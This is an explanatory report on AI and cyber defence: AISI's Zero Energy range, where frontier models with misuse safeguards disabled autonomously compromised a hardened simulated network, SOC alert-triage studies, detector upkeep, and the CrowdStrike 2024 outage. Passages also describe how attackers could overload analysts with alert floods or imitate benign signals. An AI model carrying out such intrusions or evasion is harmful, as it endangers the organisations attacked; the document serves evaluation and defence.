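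Mandiant judged that breaches in 2025 were not yet "the direct result of AI", and that most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. This judgement is unusually restrained for a company that sells AI-based defence, but it covers only 2025, and most of the cases above came later.

### A hardened network with nobody responding

Tests can show what AI agents are capable of before attackers use them widely. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for models to attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest range so far. Zero Energy had much stronger security than earlier ranges and, unlike them, contained no weak path planted by the designers.

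The simulated company did sensitive research. It had separate systems for office work, administration and research. It also had endpoint protection and a dedicated computer for privileged administrative work. The model started without a network login, on a computer that could reach the network. It had to recover the stored form of the main administrator's password for the research systems, which would give it control of them. AISI told the model the goal but not how to achieve it.

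Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

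*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that automated endpoint protection was running, but there was no SOC, and neither people nor AI responded to incidents. The result therefore shows that these models can get through a well-built network defended only by automated tools, but not whether they could do so without a competent analyst noticing. If the runs did raise alerts, a SOC would usually have had many hours to act on them, compared with the average breakout time of 29 minutes.

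Other conditions helped the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards against misuse, and a mistake in the router's configuration let the models make outside connections look internal. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it didn't work well in the simulation. However, AISI thinks larger budgets or human guidance could have made the attacks more effective. The National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the network's design, urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

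Even with these caveats, models improved greatly over 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a range with 32 steps and about 20 computers. AISI estimated that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. That network had no active defenders or defensive tools either, and models were not penalised for setting off alerts. By the end of the year, models were completing a much harder network on every attempt.

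### Whether "machine speed" is new

In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (September 2026), Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, rejects two claims vendors often make, that AI attackers now move at "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them.

Hutchins first cites three worms that spread without AI. In 1988, the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003, SQL Slammer infections doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable machine within ten minutes. WannaCry spread to somewhere between 3 million and 16 million computers. Hutchins points out that a language model is much slower than ordinary code, and estimates that WannaCry could infect hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer a greeting.

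He also argues that most criminals have little use for generative AI so far. They want something cheap that works, and they can already buy malware and other services from specialists. News coverage makes AI attacks seem more common than they are because every one makes headlines while ordinary phishing doesn't. His example is PromptLock, which the press called the first AI-powered ransomware. It turned out to be a university research project that nobody had used in an attack.

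The blogger at flyingpenguin agrees with Hutchins's practical advice but not with his use of evidence. Hutchins accepts CrowdStrike's 29-minute average but rejects its 89% figure, although both come from the same company's data. He bases his view of criminals' habits on more than a decade of access to their systems, but readers can't check that evidence or CrowdStrike's records. He also leaves out the Addis Ababa case, in which a novice with a consumer subscription did what Hutchins suggests few criminals are doing.

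On speed, the records mostly support Hutchins. The most dramatic figure is the fall in hand-off time from eight hours to 22 seconds, which Mandiant attributes to cooperation between criminals. Hutchins also notes that breakout times were falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A reply on flyingpenguin says attackers could get earlier AI coding tools in 2021, but those tools suggested code and could not run an intrusion, so the objection seems minor. CrowdStrike does attribute the latest fall in breakout times to AI, but its announcement does not compare intrusions with and without AI.

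The evidence for a break is stronger for adaptation and skill than for speed. The models in Zero Energy worked out an attack on a network they had never seen, and the amateur in Addis Ababa had software that made up for his lack of knowledge. Slammer was faster than either, but like other worms it could only repeat the same attack everywhere, so one update or one signature could stop most copies of it.

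Hutchins's argument about cost has also quickly become outdated. He used an AISI test of Mythos to estimate that a successful AI compromise cost between $8,000 and $42,000, and argued that a criminal group could hire people for less. Three months later, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168, about a fiftieth of his lower figure. A criminal would still have to bypass the safeguards that AISI had switched off, which could take time and money, but the cost of running the model is no longer much of an obstacle.

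His claim that AI isn't needed for defence is harder to test. He recommends measures such as Credential Guard, regular changes of credentials, dividing the network into separate parts, and automatic quarantine of infected computers. Zero Energy was a well-secured network and was still compromised, which counts against relying on such basics alone, but AISI had turned off Credential Guard and had nobody responding to alerts. A simple rule can quarantine a computer without AI, but by recommending that this be automatic, he concedes that waiting for a person to approve it may take too long.

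## What alert records and studies of analysts show about human review

Zero Energy had no analysts responding to alerts. On a real network, how much analysts would help depends on how many alerts they receive, how well they judge them and how long each alert waits for review. Organisations rarely publish their alert records because they are sensitive. One of the fullest public accounts comes from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois, which let researchers study its alert logs.

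### Four years of alerts at a supercomputing centre

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115.6 million network alerts from NCSA's security operations centre, recorded between April 2018 and July 2022. The centre's nine members protected thousands of servers and more than 17,000 users. Predefined rules generated the alerts from the output of Zeek, a network-monitoring program, so the study is evidence about reviewing alerts, not about how well learned detectors perform.

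The SOC received an average of about 134,700 alerts a day until August 2020, and 25,000 a day from December 2020. The first period included heavy scanning by a botnet, and the rules were better tuned in the second. By then, the SOC also had a system that automatically blocked the addresses behind some alerts. It dealt with 44.9% of alerts in the second period, leaving about 13,800 a day. Spending 10 minutes on each would take 287 eight-hour shifts, so nine people can't have investigated them one by one.

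The researchers sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the second period by cause.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempts | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

The figures for failed attempts and benign triggers are minimums, because the researchers counted only clear cases. The unknown alerts could include successful attacks that nobody noticed.

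Of the 1,114 alerts from successful attacks, 1,101 came from a single intrusion. The two other successful attacks in the period caused the remaining 13.

About 2.7 million of the benign triggers reported logging failures or additions to the network, which are hardly security alerts. Without these, benign triggers would make up about 30% of alerts. Another 2.7 million came from outside security firms testing the network with the SOC's agreement. Some harmless causes were hard to trace because nobody had written them down. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking system.

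### What the alerts caught and missed

The intrusion behind the 1,101 alerts took place in November 2021. At 03:42, an attacker got into a server through a database account that had no password. This raised no alert. Two minutes later, the server began scanning computers outside the centre, which raised the first alert. An analyst recognised the attack and cut off the server at 07:11, almost three and a half hours after that alert.

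This computer had 1,100 alerts in four hours, compared with an average of 0.14 for computers on the network. But the alerts came in the middle of the night, when fewer analysts were available. Yang and colleagues also point out that the intrusion would have been hard to detect if the attacker had stayed quiet after getting in.

The researchers looked for alerts from 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. Four raised no relevant network alert, so more analysts reading the same queue would not have found them. Account owners reported two of these four, and other people or tools found the other two. In three of the four, the attacker used someone's account to take a small amount of data or send a few phishing emails. In the fourth, the attacker used the centre's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

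The SOC wrote a new rule in response to the mining case, and the rule later caught someone else mining. That case raised a single alert on a day with almost 25,000 others.

NCSA also had reports on 227 successful attacks since 2002. Of the 96 with both start and discovery times on record, the SOC discovered 66% on the day they began. Investigations took much longer. For 28 attacks after 2016, they lasted 53 days on average and 253 at most, measured in elapsed time rather than hours of work. In the database case, the SOC did not restore a copy of the server for examination until six weeks after the intrusion. Most attacks were discovered during working hours, especially between 8 and 10 in the morning, although more of them had begun outside those hours.

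Parts of NCSA's network are open to researchers anywhere in the world, so a login from abroad is less suspicious there than it would be at a bank. The study also left out alerts from endpoint products, so the 0.01% figure could be very different for an EDR product. Eleven attacks are too few to estimate how often network alerts miss an intrusion.

### Why analysts call correct alerts false

One lead analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that 99% of his SOC's alarms were false positives, but "we still have to look at them". When the researchers asked practitioners what they meant by "false positive", they learned that most of these alarms were benign triggers, which correctly match a rule but have a harmless cause. This may explain why an earlier interview study found that SOC staff did not consider false positives a major problem. Staff may not blame a tool for benign triggers, even though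 they still have to investigate them.

Some alerts really are false alarms. One of the SOCs had a customer that sold drop tables, apparently a kind of folding furniture. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an attack alert. The SOC couldn't turn the rule off because it might also catch a real attack.

To recognise a benign trigger, an analyst usually needs knowledge they don't have. One team investigated a surge of unusual traffic before learning that someone had installed a new security tool without telling them. The network team, who sat next to them, didn't know either. Analysts at outside firms may know even less, because a customer can withhold its logs or classify its network diagrams. Some also fear looking incompetent or incurring fines if they miss something, so they forward doubtful alarms to the customer's staff to judge.

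Senior managers helped choose the interviewees, who came from seven SOCs, five of them in the UK. Only two of the 20 people in the accompanying survey used tools based on machine learning. NCSA's records support the finding that benign triggers are common, but not the 99% figure, which was one person's impression.

Benign triggers also help intruders who misuse administration tools, because an analyst who has closed dozens of alerts about ordinary maintenance will probably expect the next one to be harmless.

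### How junior analysts judge alerts

Kersten and colleagues tested this kind of judgement with ten junior analysts at a commercial SOC in Eindhoven. Each analyst reviewed 80 alerts from a pool of 200 and decided which were worth escalating. Most of the alerts came from a customer's network, but the researchers created 22 of them by replaying recorded malware attacks.

Five analysts worked in their usual way. The other five followed a structured procedure that took them, in order, through the four triage checks described earlier, from the alert's relevance to signs of a successful attack. The researchers measured accuracy on 50 alerts that a more senior analyst had also judged.

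| Alerts | Correct, usual method | Correct, structured procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Worth escalating | 65.9% | 88.6% |
| Not worth escalating | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| All | 82% | 92% |

The procedure helped only with the most important alerts. Analysts who used it wrongly dismissed 5 of 44 such alerts, compared with 15 of 44 for analysts who used their usual method.

Many of the mistakes came from relying on one piece of evidence. One analyst dismissed an alert about malware contacting its controller because the connection contained only ten packets, fewer than a supposed minimum of 50. The SOC had no such minimum for this type of alert, and the number came from a rule of thumb for password guessing, a different attack. Two other analysts dismissed a real alert because alerts of that type had usually been harmless. An analyst using the procedure had the same expectation, remarking that the type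 was "never interesting for us", but escalated the alert after collecting more evidence.

The procedure may not explain all of the improvement, because the first five recruits received it along with extra training, and the next five received neither. The researchers also didn't measure whether the procedure took longer. In the experiment, 11% of the alerts came from attacks, compared with about one in 13,000 at NCSA. Analysts who almost never see a real attack might do worse.

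*A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, 2025), a later study, helps to explain the mistakes. Five junior analysts at the same SOC thought aloud during 400 investigations. The alerts appear to be the same 200, so this is not independent evidence. The analysts considered the affected computer's behaviour and other context in 97% of investigations, but related alerts in only 48%. They often recalled that a type of alert was common, but searched the records to check this only once.

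In 24 investigations, an analyst dismissed an alert because the supposedly malicious website had returned a "page not found" error. This is a sensible shortcut, because the error suggests that the attack failed. But an attacker who knew which signs analysts treat as proof of failure could try to imitate them, although neither experiment tested this.

The researchers then built the procedure into the SOC's software, which reminded analysts of each step and collected some of the evidence automatically. In a small trial with four other analysts and 36 investigations, analysts using the tool gathered more of the relevant information about attacks in fewer actions.

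### What surveys add about workload

Surveys cover more organisations, but they rely on what people report about their own workplaces, and security vendors paid for all those below.

In the Rapid7-sponsored *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge in detecting threats, up from 64% in 2024. The share who put the frequency of false positives above 80% rose from 13% to 20%. The survey didn't separate false alarms from benign triggers, and some of the change could be because different people answered. Respondents also reported slower reactions to confirmed threats. 38% said their organisation typically took hours, up from 33%, and only 3% said seconds, down from 8%.

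In Crowley's 2026 survey, which Horizon3.ai sponsored, 59% of 69 security leaders said management paid close attention to hiring and keeping SOC staff, compared with 32% of practitioners. The SANS Institute (2026) said this gap had held every year, which is hard to reconcile with the survey report's statement that 2026 was the first year with a separate set of questions for leaders.

The same survey found that 70% of SOCs report the number of incidents they handle, making it the most common measure of their work. That number shows how busy a SOC is, but not how many attacks it missed.

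*SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), which Elastic sponsored, reports that a typical SOC has about ten full-time staff and that 79% of SOCs operate around the clock. If ten people each work 40 hours a week in a SOC that never closes, an average of only two or three are on duty at a time (400 staff hours spread over 168 hours). If they did nothing but triage and spent 10 minutes on each alert, they could review about 340 alerts a day.

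Many SOCs receive far more alerts than that. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) summarises a Ponemon Institute survey in which the average organisation had 4,330 alerts a day, seven people to manage them, and time to investigate 37% of them. If each of the seven worked an eight-hour day, they would have about two minutes per investigated alert. Either most of these investigations are very brief or software does much of the investigating. Crogl, which commissioned the survey, sells AI for investigating alerts.

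A similar claim, that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated, has weaker support. The SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which the vendor TandemTrace sponsored, attributes this figure to the 2025 SOC survey, but it does not appear in Crowley's report on the survey.

### How evasion becomes work for analysts

A simple example shows why even an accurate detector can overwhelm a SOC. Suppose a company's systems produce 10 million events a day, of which 10 are malicious. The detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags:

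- 10 × 0.9 = 9 malicious events
- 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 harmless events

Only about one alert in 1,100 is real. More generally, if b is the share of events that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alerts that are real is

db / (db + f(1 − b)).

When attacks are this rare, the false positive rate matters much more than the detection rate. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add one real alert a day, while halving the false positive rate would remove 5,000 false ones.

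At 10 minutes each, the 10,009 alerts would take about 1,668 hours to review, or 209 eight-hour shifts. Kersten and colleagues estimated the 10 minutes with senior analysts when planning their experiment; it is not a measured average. The SANS Institute's paper also assumes 10 minutes per alert, and calculates that 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts.

Suppose attackers start altering their files and traffic to get lower scores. To keep catching nine of the ten malicious events, the company lowers its detection threshold, so more harmless events score above it. If the false positive rate rises to 0.5%, there are about 50,000 false alerts a day, and reviewing every alert takes 1,042 shifts. The detector catches as many attacks as before, but only about one alert in 5,600 is real.

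Evasion has therefore multiplied the analysts' workload by five, even though no more attacks get past the detector than before. If the company can't take on the extra work, it can keep the old threshold and miss more of the altered attacks, or lower the threshold and leave most of the alerts unread.

Analysts' mistakes add to the problem. If the company kept the original threshold and its analysts were as accurate as the junior analysts in Eindhoven, those working in their usual way would escalate about six of the nine real alerts each day, along with about 540 harmless ones. With the structured procedure, they would escalate eight real alerts and still about 540 harmless ones. More senior analysts would then have to find the few real alerts among hundreds of harmless ones.

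### Why delays rise so steeply

The number of shifts understates the problem, because it is calculated as if analysts always had an alert to work on. Alerts arrive unevenly, and an analyst with nothing to do at 10 o'clock can't use that time to work through a burst of alerts that arrives at 11.

Suppose one analyst takes 10 minutes per alert on average, and so can handle six an hour. If alerts arrive at random and the time each one takes varies randomly too, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before the analyst starts on an alert:

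wait = 10 minutes × u / (1 − u).

Here u is the share of the analyst's capacity in use. As u approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. The table also gives the average wait for five analysts who share a queue.

| Capacity in use | Wait, one analyst | Wait, five analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| 80% | 40 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 15 minutes |
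| 95% | 3.2 hours | 35 minutes |
| 99% | 16.5 hours | 3.3 hours |

Sharing a queue makes waits much shorter, but they still rise steeply near full capacity. For five analysts, going from 90% to 95% of capacity adds only three alerts every two hours but more than doubles the average wait, to 35 minutes. That is longer than the average breakout time of 29 minutes that CrowdStrike reported. Above 100%, the backlog keeps growing until fewer alerts arrive or analysts start skipping some.

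An attacker can exploit this by triggering extra alerts. If 300 arrive at once and five analysts take them in order, the next alert waits about ten hours. NCSA's reports include cases of attackers using denial-of-service attacks to distract the SOC from the real intrusion, although most of the attacks that went undiscovered for a long time happened before 2011. Analysts can easily spot a crude flood of alerts from one source and dismiss them as a group. Varied alerts that resemble everyday benign triggers would be harder to dismiss. The altered harmless programs described earlier, which classifiers mistook for malware, could produce such alerts.

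Analysts can limit the damage by reviewing the most serious alerts first. This works only if the severity ratings are right, and it gives attackers a reason to make alerts about their attacks look minor, because minor alerts wait longest.

### Fewer alerts instead of more analysts

A SOC doesn't have to review every alert separately. Better rules can remove alerts that nobody needs to see, and software can group related ones into a single case. When analysts are close to full capacity, even a small reduction in alerts can shorten waits considerably. If five analysts are at 99% of capacity, removing 9% of their alerts brings them down to 90%, and the average wait falls from over three hours to 15 minutes.

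NCSA's records suggest much larger reductions are possible, because benign triggers and failed attempts made up 76% of its alerts. If the company in the example could remove the same share, its 209 shifts would fall to about 50. If it could then group the remaining alerts into cases of ten, and each case still took 10 minutes, it would need about five shifts, which a SOC with ten staff could manage.

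A single rule can also cover many alerts. In the database intrusion, 1,069 of the alerts came from login attempts that used the same username and password. Yang and colleagues found the same pair in another 3,377 alerts, and the SOC added a rule to block such attempts automatically. They also found that the three successful attacks in the second period all involved rare combinations of alerts. Ranking computers by how rare their alerts are might bring real attacks to the top of the queue, but three attacks are too few to show that this would work reliably.

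These methods have drawbacks. To identify the benign triggers, the researchers had to go through every category of alert with two SOC analysts, and they still couldn't explain almost a quarter of the total. The automatic blocking also made mistakes, since about two in five of the alerts it acted on were benign triggers.

Grouping can also discard information that investigators need later. When an attacker scanned 200 computers, NCSA's software recorded one alert and left out the list of targets. As a result, only 52% of the alerts in the second period identified a target. The researchers recovered many of the missing targets from much larger connection logs, but the centre deletes those logs after two years.

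Exceptions can also become a weakness, as Cylance's whitelist did. If a SOC ignores alerts from an approved scanner, it will also ignore the alerts caused by an intruder who takes over that scanner, so someone has to keep checking that each exception is still safe.

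## The manual upkeep of detectors: labels, retraining, rules and updates

Besides reviewing alerts, people decide what a detector looks for and have to revise it when attackers change their methods. Someone has to obtain examples of a new attack, label them, retrain a model or write a rule, test the result, approve it and send it to customers. Until then, the detector may miss the attack, leaving analysts with no alert to review.

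### From a new attack to an updated detector

Researchers have timed parts of this cycle, mostly for attacks on newly published software flaws, because these have a clear starting date. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) examined 45 such flaws and found published detection rules for 37. For 33 of those 37, a working demonstration of the attack was published before the first rule, a median of 22 days earlier. CrowdStrike found that most of the exploitation it observed came within 48 hours of a public demonstration, so a rule published three weeks later will often be too late. Some commercial products may have had unpublished rules sooner, and a general rule might still catch what the intruder does next.

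Many rules look for indicators of compromise. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024) tracked when these indicators became public. For one flaw, the first indicators appeared two days after disclosure, but it took another 54 days for all 63 to appear. For another, none appeared for 30 days, and then 149 addresses were published over the next 46. A defender who loads only the first list will miss many of the indicators published later.

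Detection rules can appear without long delays. *Security* (2018) studied rules from 2007 to 2016 for Snort, a widely used network intrusion detection system. Many appeared on the day a flaw was disclosed and some earlier, but a significant share came two weeks or more afterwards.

A finished rule then has to reach customers. *Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management* (2026) looks at products that check whether a company runs software with known flaws. The check compares version numbers, which is trivial for a computer, but customers have to wait for the vendor to release it. This takes hours for the most urgent flaws and days for routine ones, mainly because of the release schedule.

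Retraining a model can also be quick. Li and colleagues' undefended detector took about 15 minutes to retrain each month. But if a vendor retrained only monthly, the next retraining would come an average of about two weeks after an attack that appeared at a random time, even if someone labelled the attack immediately.

### Concept drift, and tests that hide it

Detectors become outdated even when nobody is trying to evade them. Concept drift is the loss of accuracy as malicious and harmless software change after training. New malware families look different from old ones, and harmless programs start using new system functions, which can cause false positives. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023) reports that the F1 score of a classifier trained on a year of apps fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months.

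A test that mixes old and new samples can hide a detector's weakness against new malware families. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malware from families it has trained on and 40% from new families. If half of next year's malware comes from new families, the detector will catch 67.5% of it. But if researchers pool both years and split the files at random, nearly every family will appear in the training data, and the measured detection rate will be close to 95%.

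Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) proposed three rules against such errors in *TESSERACT*. All training files must be older than the test files. Harmless and malicious files must come from the same period, or a model can score well by recognising a file's age. The test must contain a realistic share of malware.

Labels can leak information from the future too. Antivirus products often miss a new file and recognise it only months later, so a researcher who collects labels afterwards has more accurate labels than any vendor had at the time. In *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2016) found that training with these later labels inflated the measured detection rate by almost 20 percentage points.

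### Choosing which files people should label

Nobody can examine every new file by hand, so researchers look for the best way to use a limited number of human labels. Miller and colleagues used 1.1 million programs submitted to VirusTotal over two and a half years, or about 1,200 a day. Without reviewers, their system caught 72% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.5%. Adding 80 accurate reviews a day, or about one file in 15, raised detection to 89%, so the system caught more than half of the malware it would otherwise have missed.

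The usual approach is to label the files the model is least sure about, those scoring near the threshold. This works poorly if the model is confidently wrong, as it often is about new kinds of malware. Chen and colleagues instead trained their model to place similar apps close together, and chose apps for labelling that fitted badly with their neighbours. Compared with the best earlier method, this cut the share of malware missed from 14% to 9% and the false positive rate from 0.86% to 0.48%.

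More recent results show that a few hundred labels a month may not be enough. The better of Herzog and colleagues' two networks had an F1 of only 48.1% with 400 labels a month, and Li and colleagues' undefended detector caught 70.3% of malware with 500. The studies used different data and measures, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of the extra 100 labels.

The cost of labelling depends on who does it. Researchers can often take labels from the combined verdicts of antivirus products for almost nothing. If an expert instead spent four hours on each of 400 files a month, the work would take 1,600 hours, or about ten full-time staff. Cheap labels carry a risk, however, because a small share of mislabelled files can train a model to let altered malware through, as Košťál and Jureček showed.

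Evasion also affects which files are selected for labelling. An altered program that scores just below the threshold may be selected, but one that scores close to zero is less likely to be, because the detector appears to have correctly classified it as harmless with high confidence. A vendor could spend part of its labelling budget on a random sample of low-scoring files, but most would be harmless, so finding the malicious ones this way would be expensive.

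### How security teams look after their rules

Hand-written rules also need upkeep, and more is known about how people do it. *Ruling the Rules* (Vermeer, van Eeten and Gañán, 2022) studied 130,000 network rules at a company that monitors hundreds of customers' networks. The company wrote some itself and bought most from two suppliers. About 85% of the rules never raised an alert in the available records, while 0.5% raised more than 80% of all alerts.

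Most rules remained in use without any meaningful update, including 65% of the company's own rules and between 68% and 97% of each purchased set. Staff told the researchers that they revised rules when they had no other work planned or when a rule raised too many alerts. Missed attacks raise no alerts, so they give staff no particular reason to look at the rule. In a sample of 50 changes to the company's own rules, 36% made a rule narrower and only 10% made one broader.

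The company tested many of its own rules before using them, and 26% of the rules in testing never reached production. It put purchased rules straight into use, assuming the supplier had checked them.

*Alert Alchemy*, a Delft study by Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023), reports interviews with 17 people who write or manage rules at nine organisations. Sixteen named the number of false positives as a measure of a rule's quality. Only three named missed attacks as a main concern, probably because they see every false positive the same day but may never learn of an attack they missed. The researchers found almost no process for telling rule writers about missed attacks.

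Testing has the same bias. One company tried new rules on its biggest customers' networks and took it as a good sign when a rule raised no alerts, because that meant it wouldn't flood the SOC. But a rule that can't detect anything also raises no alerts. Real attacks are too rare for a short trial to show whether a rule can detect them, so a team would have to replay a recorded one.

Customers can't easily correct purchased rules, because the supplier's next update overwrites the correction, so they often have to choose between keeping a noisy rule and switching it off. One supplier sent out a rule that raised an alert whenever a computer used an outdated file-sharing protocol. Many companies still used the protocol for ordinary work, and an interviewee said the rule "broke everything" when it went live.

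### Which design choices create needless work

*Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Zambon and colleagues, 2025) investigated why some rules are so noisy, using 390 days of records from two customers of a commercial SOC. The records included about 30 million alerts and 42 incidents.

One noisy rule raised an alert whenever someone requested the administration page of ColdFusion, a program for building websites. Most of its false positives came from servers that didn't run ColdFusion and so couldn't have been vulnerable. Even when a server did run it, the alert didn't show whether the visitor had got in. The researchers solved this by making the rule wait for the server's reply and raise an alert only if the reply granted access.

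The researchers drew up six design principles from 54 noisy rules and interviews with two experts. They then compared 182 rules, grouped by attack type, to estimate how much each design choice affected the number of needless alerts. The table shows the largest significant effects.

| Design choice | Rules compared | Change in needless alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack itself, not something loosely associated with it | 81, for various exploits | −78% |
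| Alert only if the attack succeeded | 9, for the Log4j flaw | −36% |
| Limit repeated alerts about the same activity | 9, for the Log4j flaw | −99% |

These estimates rest on very few rules. Only six of the 81 exploit rules relied on a loose association, and only two of the nine Log4j rules checked whether the attack had succeeded. The direction of each effect is plausible, but another SOC shouldn't expect the same percentages.

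Broader patterns had the opposite effect in three of the six groups, where rules written to match variations of an attack produced 0.8 to 1.9 more needless alerts per rule each day. These figures quantify the trade-off noted earlier for Sigma rules, between making rules hard to evade and saving analysts' time.

A senior analyst then rewrote some of the noisiest rules to follow the principles. Over 27 days in the SOC's live environment, the new versions raised 167,245 fewer alerts than the originals, a drop of 98%. That is roughly 6,200 fewer alerts a day, although analysts would have dismissed many of the repeats as a group.

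It is less certain whether the new rules catch as many attacks. In a test on CIC-IDS2017, one of the flawed network datasets described earlier, the old and new rules detected the same successful attacks, and the new rules ignored failed attempts by design. The live trial counted alerts but didn't measure missed attacks.

The incident records also show that a SOC needs old rules as well as new ones. Rules no more than a week old helped detect seven of the 42 incidents, four of which would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Ten other incidents were caught only by rules that nobody had updated for at least two years. One rule, written for a well-known banking trojan and last changed in 2014, detected a different infection that behaved similarly. Deleting old rules to save effort would have lost more incidents than adding new ones a week late.

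### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Pressure to update quickly can lead a vendor to skip checks. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running Falcon, its EDR product. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the computers that crashed were at airlines, hospitals and banks.

The update contained new patterns for detecting suspicious behaviour, but no new software or learned model. CrowdStrike released such patterns often, so that customers would be protected against new attack methods without waiting for a new version of Falcon. According to the company's analysis, published that August, the patterns could use 21 pieces of information about an event, but the software supplied only 20. Earlier patterns had accepted any value for the twenty-first, so the mismatch had done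 no harm. One of the new patterns required a specific value, so Falcon tried to read the missing item from beyond the end of the list and crashed. Because Falcon runs in the most privileged part of Windows, the whole computer crashed too.

An automatic checker had approved the update because it was also built on the assumption that there were 21 values. CrowdStrike relied on that checker, on tests from months before and on the success of earlier, similar updates.

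| Missing safeguard | CrowdStrike's change |
|---|---|
| Confirming that the software supplied every value the patterns could use | A check when the company builds the software |
| Preventing Falcon from reading past the end of the list | A check while Falcon is running |
| Testing patterns that used the last value | Tests that cover every value |
| Trying the update on a few computers first | Release in stages |
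| Letting customers delay new patterns | Settings that control when and where they arrive |

Customers had already been able to delay new versions of the software, but not new patterns, so even a company that deliberately ran an older version of Falcon could have its computers crash.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers that had already crashed still needed someone to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the affected machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

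Releasing a rule in stages gives attackers a little more time, but an hour or two of watching the first group matters very little if the rule took three weeks to write. The delay matters more in an emergency, when the vendor has a rule within hours and attackers are already using the flaw. Even then, the vendor can shorten the wait without skipping the first group.

### Why defenders need permission

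In September 2026, Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued that such risks prevent defenders from using AI as freely as attackers do. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* opens with security researcher Halvar Flake's remark that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political.

In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports Chismon's argument that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. Chismon reasons that an attacker's AI agent can tell whether an exploit worked and can usually try again if it didn't, while a defender often has no comparable sign of success. Defenders also work on systems that other people are using, so a patch can disable remote access and a new firewall rule can stop part of the business. For some board members, he adds, there is little difference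 between an attack that takes down the company's systems and a defensive mistake that does the same.

Companies often do this weighing through a change approval and a maintenance window, an agreed period when staff may interrupt a service. If the window is on Sunday and the fix arrives on Monday, the company waits six days even if nobody objects. Budgets also limit what a detector may do. At one organisation in the Delft interviews, analysts could handle about 300 alerts a day, almost exactly the number its purchased rules produced. Adding rules to catch more attacks would have meant hiring people or leaving alerts unread.

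The argument about feedback seems a little too strong. Defenders can get a clear result by replaying an attack to see whether the new rule catches it. It is harder to establish that the rule won't disrupt anything else, and the CrowdStrike failure was a disruption of this kind. Chismon's case for human approval is therefore strongest for changes that can interrupt a service, and weaker for a rule that only raises alerts.

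The NCSC suggests judging each use of automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, and starting with low-risk work such as summarising reports. By those standards, the CrowdStrike update was a poor candidate for instant release, since it reached millions of machines at once and withdrawing it didn't repair them.

### Which delays automation can remove

Waiting for a scheduled release is the easiest delay to remove because it involves no judgement. *Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management* proposes protecting customers from disclosed flaws without waiting for people to write detection rules. For simple version checks, the customer's own system could in principle check its software list against each flaw as soon as the flaw is published.

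Writing rules for attacks is harder, but software can do part of it. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* presents Encore, a system that turns public demonstrations of an attack into rules for searching a company's logs. Encore could interpret all the relevant steps of a demonstration for 651 of 1,186 flaws that the US government lists as exploited and that have become public since 2019. This could remove much of the 22-day gap for those flaws. Encore can't help before someone publishes a demonstration, and only about 60% of the demonstrations in the study's collection cause events that appear in ordinary logs. An attacker may also depart from the demonstrated method, so a person might still need to broaden the rule.

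Labelling is only partly automatic. Software can label familiar files by running them, comparing them with known malware and collecting other products' verdicts. Automatic labels are least reliable for unfamiliar files, which are the ones most worth labelling.

Testing can also be automated, and probably should be, since a computer could have done most of the checks CrowdStrike lacked. Watching the first group of machines to receive an update takes time even when automated, because some faults appear only after hours of normal use.

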